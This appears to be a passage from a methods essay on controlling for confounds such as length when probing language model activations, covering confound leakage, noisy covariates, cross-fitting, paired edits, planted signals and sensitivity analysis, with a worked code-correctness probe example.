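| 0.15 to 0.50 | 532 | 88.3% |
| 0.50 to 1.10 | 475 | 34.5% |

The share goes up and down as the score rises, so a linear model finds almost no trend, while a random forest can learn the separate ranges. Weon and Kang couldn't test their explanation by excluding the extreme scores, because only 6.5% of the examples would have remained. But the problem didn't appear on question-answering datasets, where the scores weren't bunched at two extremes.

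*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2022) studied the same danger in medical and other data. For example, suppose a feature is always 0 or 1, and averages 0.52 for forum answers and 0.50 for encyclopedia answers. Subtracting each source's average leaves values of 0.48 and −0.52 for the forum, and 0.50 and −0.50 for the encyclopedia. Both averages are now zero, so a linear probe can't use the feature to identify the source. But each of the four values occurs in only one source, so a decision tree can identify it perfectly.

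To test an extreme case, Hamdan and colleagues used the label itself as the covariate. A decision tree predicting whether a bank's customers would sign up for a savings product had an AUC of 0.75. Regressing the label out of the features should have lowered the AUC, but it rose to 0.98. The edited features still had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals, so the change would have been hard to notice by inspection.

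They then shuffled each feature among the customers before the regression, which destroyed any real relationship with the label. The tree scored 0.52 without the regression and 0.98 with it, so the information came from the regression.

The effect also occurs with ordinary covariates. In a study of speech recordings from 126 people, a random forest detected attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) with an AUC of 0.71. Removing age, sex, education and depression scores raised the AUC to 0.86. When Hamdan and colleagues removed only depression, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, the AUC was 0.91, and it was still 0.84 with shuffled recordings. Much of the higher score could have come from depression, but a clinician might have taken it as better detection of ADHD.

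Leakage was more likely with skewed features, features with rounded values, and larger numbers of features. Activations are not usually restricted to a few values, so skewness is probably the greater concern for them. Shuffling is a useful check but can miss leakage. In one simulation where the feature and the target were related only through the covariate, removing the covariate raised R squared from 0.29 to 0.42, but shuffling did not reveal the leakage.

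This kind of leakage can happen only when the edit uses each example's covariate value, as Oracle LEACE does. In preliminary experiments by EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the erased concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the concept, because it computes the edited activation from the original activation alone.

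The same reasoning helps to interpret another result from Pradhan and Goley, who projected out a direction for jargon density (the share of a message's words that are technical terms) from the activations of Qwen 32B. The average AUC of their probe rose from 0.83 to 0.93. A fixed projection can't add jargon density to the activations, so the rise must have another cause. Messages with misapplied methods contained more jargon than the others in two subjects but less in the third, so a probe that used density would have made errors when applied across subjects.

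### Covariates measured with error

Regressing out a noisy measure of a covariate, like matching on one, leaves part of the real covariate in place. A measure's reliability equals its squared correlation with the true variable. If difficulty ratings have a reliability of 0.7, regressing them out leaves 30% of the variance in true difficulty.

This can be enough to create a false result. Suppose a feature of the activations and a model's success each correlate at 0.6 with true difficulty and are otherwise unrelated. They then correlate at 0.36. Controlling for true difficulty would reduce that correlation to zero, but controlling for the ratings reduces it only to 0.14. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the feature predicts success beyond difficulty.

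*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) uses simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths to show how a false relationship can survive controlling for a poorly measured covariate. Both rise in hot weather and correlate at 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, reduces it only to 0.33. The false relationship was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

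More data make this error more likely, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the part the control missed. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often a test with a nominal error rate of 5% would find an effect that doesn't exist. With a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the rate was 16% for 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, and 25% for 30,000 observations and correlations of 0.2. So probing studies can't solve this problem with larger datasets.

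An exact token count can still be a noisy measure of the relevant length. Pradhan and Goley removed the length of the whole prompt, although only one source's message differed between the two conditions. In venture capital, where prompt length was useless as a predictor, the messages with misapplied jargon averaged 154 characters and the others 166. The other three messages in the prompt also varied in length, which obscured this difference. Removing prompt length could therefore have left some information about the length of the message that differed.

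### Fitting the removal on the wrong examples

Fitting the regression that removes a covariate on the test examples can produce misleading results. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. When they regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets, the predictions were worse than they should have been. In some realistic simulations, this method produced predictions significantly worse than chance.

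A classifier can do worse than guessing after a covariate is regressed out, and the reason is easiest to see when the covariate is identical to the label. Suppose a feature is unrelated to whether a program passes its tests. Regressing out the label over the whole dataset makes the feature's average exactly the same for passing and failing programs. If passing programs happen to score 0.1 higher than failing ones in the 80% of the data used for training, they must score 0.4 lower in the remaining 20%, assuming both parts have the same mix of passes and failures. A probe that learns the difference from the training data will then rank the test programs the wrong way round.

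Snoek and colleagues found that the bias disappeared when they fitted the regression on the training data alone and applied it unchanged to the test data. Researchers have since used this procedure elsewhere. For example, *Family lexicon* uses it to remove the effect of name length from brain recordings of people thinking about familiar people and places. Snoek and colleagues also tried dropping people to balance the groups on brain size, but this made accuracy too high because the people dropped tended to be hard to classify.

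When there is no separate training set, researchers can use cross-fitting. They divide the data into parts and compute the removal for each part from a regression fitted on the others. Weon and Kang used cross-fitting, but also tried omitting it for a nonlinear eraser that replaces each score by its rank among examples with similar surface features. With cross-fitting, a random forest could recover the surface classifier's decision no better than chance. Without it, the random forest's AUC was between 0.56 and 0.65.

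Cross-fitting doesn't help if the regression has too many covariates for the amount of data. In the SNLI experiment, Weon and Kang had about 8,000 word features and only 2,400 examples. Ordinary least squares, which doesn't penalize large weights, hid the surface classifier's decision. But the regression had mostly fitted noise, and subtracting its predictions lowered the score's agreement with the true labels from 0.958 to 0.534.

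The parts must also be independent of each other. In the ASNQ dataset, each question has several candidate answers. When Weon and Kang divided the candidates at random, answers to the same question ended up in different parts, so the regression could learn something about a question before making predictions for it. The residualized score then had a correlation of 0.047 with the surface classifier's output, just under their limit of 0.05. When they kept all the answers to a question together, the correlation was 0.139, and they withdrew the claim that the surface signal was gone.

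## How can a researcher test whether a control removed signal?

After controlling for length, a researcher can check that the score no longer correlates with it. This check passes whether the control removed an artefact or part of the target property. The best way to tell these cases apart is to run an experiment on the texts themselves.

### Edit one property at a time

A researcher can lengthen a programming problem without making it harder, or make it harder without lengthening it. The test has four steps:

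1. Fit the control on ordinary, unedited examples and freeze it.
2. Change only the covariate, for example by adding background story, and measure how far the score moves with and without the control.
3. Change only the target property, for example by tightening a condition while keeping the token count the same, and measure again.
4. Change the target property and let the covariate change as it normally would.

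In the earlier example, an activation equals difficulty plus noise, and difficulty correlates with length at 0.6, so the regression subtracts 0.6 for each standard deviation of length. Padding a problem by one standard deviation leaves the activation unchanged but lowers the residual by 0.6. If the activation had responded only to length, padding would have changed it, and the regression would have cancelled that change. Padding therefore affects the score more after the control if the control removed signal, and less if it removed an artefact.

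Step 3 can't detect signal lost to regression, because regression subtracts the same amount from two texts of equal length. Step 4 can, because making a problem one standard deviation harder normally adds 0.6 standard deviations of length. The activation then rises by 1, but the residual rises by only 0.64. Step 3 does work for concept erasure, which doesn't use the text's length once it has been fitted.

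Editing only the covariate isn't enough to test whether a control removed signal. On the reading-comprehension data, Weon and Kang changed how many words a sentence shared with the question, but not whether it contained the answer. The raw relevance score changed a lot, while the residualized score barely changed. The control had removed the effect of word overlap, but, as they acknowledge, this doesn't show that overlap has nothing to do with relevance.

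Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and measured how a reward model's scores changed. One film review full of typos had a reward of −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel, it also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. From this rewrite alone, a researcher might conclude that opening with a vowel lowers the reward.

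Their solution is to have GPT-4o reverse its own edit and then compare the two rewritten versions, which are both spelled correctly. Here both scored −5.6, so the false effect disappeared. When they added typos to more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward doesn't depend on the target property. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may drop a condition when it shortens a problem and add an explanation when it lengthens one. Still, the method estimated that the effect of length on a sentiment classifier was close to zero, and they had expected no effect.

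Paired edits are the best test because they supply information that collecting more ordinary data can't. Xu and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's comparisons constrain the estimate of its bias. When each answer had a terse and an elaborated version, the evidence grew from 10.8 to 172.7 nats (units of log-likelihood) as the number of pairs rose from 8 to 40. Without the pairing, the evidence was zero at every sample size.

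### Test where covariate and target are uncorrelated

The next best test is to train the raw and controlled probes on ordinary data, then compare them on examples where the covariate doesn't correlate with the target. Holstege and colleagues used this design to compare erasers on biographies. They kept profession and gender uncorrelated in the test set, however strongly the two correlated in training. Test accuracy then measures how much information about profession each eraser leaves for a regularized classifier.

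The table shows the results of the test for two versions of the worked example. In the second version, the activation equals difficulty plus length plus noise. Each cell gives the activation's correlation with difficulty before and after regressing out length, with the regression fitted on the ordinary data.

| What the activation tracks | Ordinary data | Uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.65 |
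| Difficulty and length | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.58 → 0.65 |

On ordinary data, the length control seems harmful whether the activation tracks only difficulty or also responds to length. On data where length and difficulty are uncorrelated, the control lowers the activation's correlation with difficulty in the first case and raises it in the second.

This test is weaker than editing when the researcher selects the examples from existing data. In the worked example, padding the examples could show whether the activation tracks difficulty or detects length plus the rest of difficulty, but selecting a subset cannot. Selection can also make the examples differ on other traits that were previously matched, as Meehl argued. It also discards data. If two yes-or-no labels are equally common and agree for 90% of examples, at most 20% of the examples can go into a balanced set.

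Writing new examples avoids these problems. Xu and colleagues assembled answers from a bank of true and false statements, so they could assign elaboration independently of correctness.

### Plant a known signal

A researcher can also add an artificial signal of known strength and measure how much of it survives. Radio astronomers used this method to correct *PAPER-64 Constraints on Reionization* (2015), which had reported an upper limit on a faint signal from hydrogen in the early universe. The analysis relied on a covariance matrix estimated from the data, which can remove part of the signal. The astronomers measured this loss by adding simulated signals to the data, rerunning the analysis and comparing the recovered power with the power they had added. They retracted the limit in an erratum because they had underestimated the loss. *Characterizing Signal Loss in the 21 cm Reionization Power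 Spectrum* (2018) uses the same approach to set upper limits.

The equivalent for a probe is:

1. Generate an artificial target property with a chosen correlation with length.
2. Add it to the activations at a known strength.
3. Rerun the whole pipeline, including the fitting of the control.
4. Compare how well a probe recovers the property with and without the control.
5. Repeat for several strengths and correlations, including a strength of zero to measure false positives.

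*Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026) uses simulation to test whether poor results come from the correction methods or from the data. It simulates every combination of four signal strengths and three sizes of difference between patient cohorts, and tests six strategies, including no correction.

When a researcher tests a control by planting a known signal in the data, varying the signal's correlation with the nuisance variable matters as much as varying its strength. Regression removes a share ρ² of the signal's variance, where ρ is that correlation, so a signal planted at zero correlation will survive almost intact. *Unifying and Generalizing Methods for Removing Unwanted Variation Based on Negative Controls* (2017) adds known signals to real gene-expression data, but describes this as a best case because the treatment labels are random with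 respect to the unwanted variation.

A researcher can also create a correlation between the nuisance variable and the signal in real data. *Correcting gene expression data when neither the unwanted variation nor the factor of interest are observed* (2012) tests corrections on 147 brain tumors of three subtypes, measured on three platforms. One design uses the measurements of every tumor from all three platforms. In the other, each subtype comes from a different platform, apart from a few samples measured on all three. In this second design, simply removing platform differences would probably destroy the subtype signal, while leaving the data uncorrected would probably sort the tumors well, so a method has to succeed in both designs.

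A researcher can use planted signals to estimate how much would be lost at an assumed correlation, but not to find the real property's actual correlation. The network may also encode the real property in directions it shares with length, so a signal planted in a random direction could survive erasure better than the real signal would.

*The Same Analysis Approach* (2017), written for neuroimaging, recommends the simpler check of running the main analysis on a single variable from the experiment's design instead of the data. In a probing study, we could replace the activations with human difficulty ratings, regress length out of them, and measure how well the residuals predict success.

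### Compare examples in narrow bands

A fourth test divides the examples into narrow length bands and scores the original probe only on comparisons within each band. It subtracts nothing, so it avoids the leakage that residualization can cause, and it doesn't assume a linear relationship with length.

In the worked example, it gives the partial correlation of 0.62. The 0.50 that remains after residualizing only the activation overstates the damage.

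Bands still have to be narrow enough to hold length nearly constant. If lengths are spread evenly, dividing them into five equal bands leaves 4% of the variance in length within each band. But each of Di Cicco's test sets had about 89 problems, so each band would contain roughly seven passes and eleven failures, and the researcher would need to average over many splits.

Comparing statements within length bands still controls for length. If difficulty makes statements longer, the bands remove the differences in difficulty that are correlated with length, and if length is a collider, they create a false association. If this test and residualization agree, that therefore supports the calculation but not the causal assumption behind it.

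### How strong would an unmeasured confounder have to be?

The opposite error is to leave a confound in place because nobody measured it. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, calculate how strong such a confounder would have to be to explain away a regression result. Their robustness value comes from two numbers that most regression software reports, the t-value of the estimate and the degrees of freedom (df), which is roughly the number of examples minus the number of coefficients:

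f = |t| / √df

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Suppose t is 4 and there are 400 degrees of freedom. Then f is 0.2 and the robustness value is 0.18. A confounder that explained 18% of the remaining variance in both the predictor and the outcome would be just strong enough to reduce the estimate to zero. The remaining variance is what is left after accounting for the measured covariates and, for the outcome, the predictor as well.

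A larger sample doesn't by itself make the result more robust to confounding. With t at 40 and 40,000 degrees of freedom, the result is far more statistically significant, but f is still 0.2 and the robustness value is still 0.18. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the remaining variance in the outcome. It would then need to explain only 3.8% of the remaining variance in the predictor to eliminate this effect.

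Judging whether a confounder of that strength is plausible requires knowledge of the subject. A measured covariate can serve as a benchmark, but Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett warn in *sensemakr*, a guide to software for this analysis, that using the covariate's observed strength directly can greatly underestimate the bias. They instead provide formal bounds, which apply to the part of the confounder that the measured covariates don't linearly predict. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that some earlier methods can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness when the measured controls correlate with the missing variable, as length and difficulty probably do.

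The robustness value can't show that a control removed signal. Cinelli and Hazlett assume that the researcher wants the estimate that adjusts for the missing confounder and all the measured covariates. If length should have been left out, the adjusted result could have a high robustness value and still not estimate the effect the researcher wants.

### What to report, and when to refuse

A report of a controlled score should give readers enough information to reinterpret the score under a different causal assumption. The table lists five items to include and compares them with Di Cicco's study.

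| Item | In the code-correctness study |
|---|---|
| Causal assumption | Treats length as a superficial property of the input, without a causal graph |
| Raw and adjusted results | AUC of 0.881 and 0.842 |
| Covariate-only baseline | AUC of 0.657 |
| Shared variance | Not reported; requires a model given both activations and length |
| Results outside any subset that improved | No subset analysis; scores for each difficulty tier would help |

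The last item matters because an average can hide opposite effects. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to mislead language models, Weon and Kang found that one correction improved performance on one type of pair and reduced it on two others.

Weon and Kang also propose a reporting procedure in which refusing to correct the score is a possible outcome. If a researcher has pairs that differ only in format, the procedure uses them to report how much the correction reduces the effect of format. Otherwise it has four steps:

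1. Train a classifier to predict the labels from surface features alone. The examples it gets wrong form the "slice" on which the correction will be tested. If the classifier is too weak, or the slice is unsuitable for another reason, the outcome is *no usable slice*.
2. Check that the score depends on the surface features and is less accurate on the slice. If either check fails, the outcome is *refused at the screen*.
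3. Apply the correction and test whether agreement with the labels improves on the slice. If the confidence interval for the improvement isn't entirely above zero, the outcome is *no gain established*.
4. If it is, the outcome is *measured slice gain*, which the researcher must report next to the change across all examples.

The researcher decides whether to adjust before looking at any adjusted result. In a separate entry, the researcher records whether the score still correlates with the surface features, but this doesn't change the outcome.

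Six of Weon and Kang's twelve main analyses ended in a refusal to correct the scores. In one, the original score had an AUC of 0.993, which left almost no errors to correct. Refusing can also mean missing a small improvement. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the relevance of sentences, surface features explained only 3.1% of the variance in its scores, below the 5% minimum for correction. Correcting the scores anyway raised agreement on the slice from 0.861 to 0.911.

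Weon and Kang admit that the procedure can't detect entanglement between the surface features and the target. In their simulation, a correction passed every preliminary check and still did serious damage, so the procedure is better at stopping unnecessary corrections than harmful ones. They say researchers should refuse to adjust if outside evidence shows entanglement. Without such evidence, researchers whose correction passes can report what it gained and lost, but can't claim that the score is now more valid.

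### Testing the code-correctness probe

We can learn almost nothing about the cause of Di Cicco's drop from its size. As with the probes for places, we could have predicted the drop without running the removal, by subtracting the variance that length explains from the variance that the activations explain. Converting Di Cicco's AUCs to squared correlations, under the same rough assumption of normal scores as before, gives 0.40 for the activations and 0.07 for length. The difference of 0.33 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.843, and the reported score was 0.842. The agreement is this close partly by luck, but the calculation is the same whether length is an artefact or a sign of difficulty.

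New evidence would have to come from further experiments. The following are proposals, and Di Cicco did not run them.

The most informative test would be to pad each problem with story text that adds no conditions, record the new activations and have the model attempt the padded problem several times. Suppose the original probe's score falls by 0.2 for every 100 extra tokens across the unedited problems. If adding 100 tokens to a problem also lowers the score by 0.2, but the model succeeds as often as before, the probe was responding to length itself. If neither the score nor the success rate changes, the score depends on something that normally accompanies length. A fall of 0.1 with no change in the success rate would suggest that about half the relationship with length is an artefact. If the success rate falls too, the padding has made the problems harder for the model, and some of the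 fall in the probe's score is correct.

| Proposed test | Result if the 0.039 was artefact | Result if it was difficulty | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad the statements | The score changes as much as length predicts, but success doesn't change | Neither changes | Padded problems and new attempts by the model |
| Compare equally difficult problems | Length still predicts success, and removing it still lowers the AUC | Length no longer predicts success, and removing it costs almost nothing | Human difficulty ratings finer than three tiers |
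| Compare problems from the same contest site | Length no longer predicts success, and removing it costs almost nothing | Length still predicts success, and removing it still lowers the AUC | The source of each problem |

No single row is decisive. Padding would also leave the score unchanged if the probe responded to a site's house style, and comparing within sites would remove real differences in difficulty if some sites set harder problems. The strongest evidence for difficulty would be that padding doesn't change the score, and that the drop persists within each site but disappears among equally difficult problems. The strongest evidence for artefact would be that padding changes the score but not success, and that the drop persists among equally difficult problems.

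The 444 problems are probably too few for the comparisons in the last two rows. Di Cicco's intervals of about ±0.01 describe variation between random splits of the same problems. By a rough calculation, the standard error from the choice of problems is about 0.02 for each AUC over the full set, and about 0.03 within a difficulty tier if each tier contains a third of the problems. Comparing two probes on the same problems reduces the error, but reliably dividing a drop of 0.039 into parts would probably take several thousand problems. Padding needs fewer problems because each one serves as its own control.

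A sensitivity analysis would address the AUC of 0.842 that remained, not the 0.039 that was lost. The AUCs imply a robustness value of very roughly 0.5, so to account for the whole result, a confounder would have to explain about half the remaining variance in both the probe's score and success. That is a lot for most nuisance variables, but perhaps not for difficulty. If difficulty explained two thirds of the remaining variance in the probe's score, it would need to explain only a little over a quarter of the remaining variance in success.
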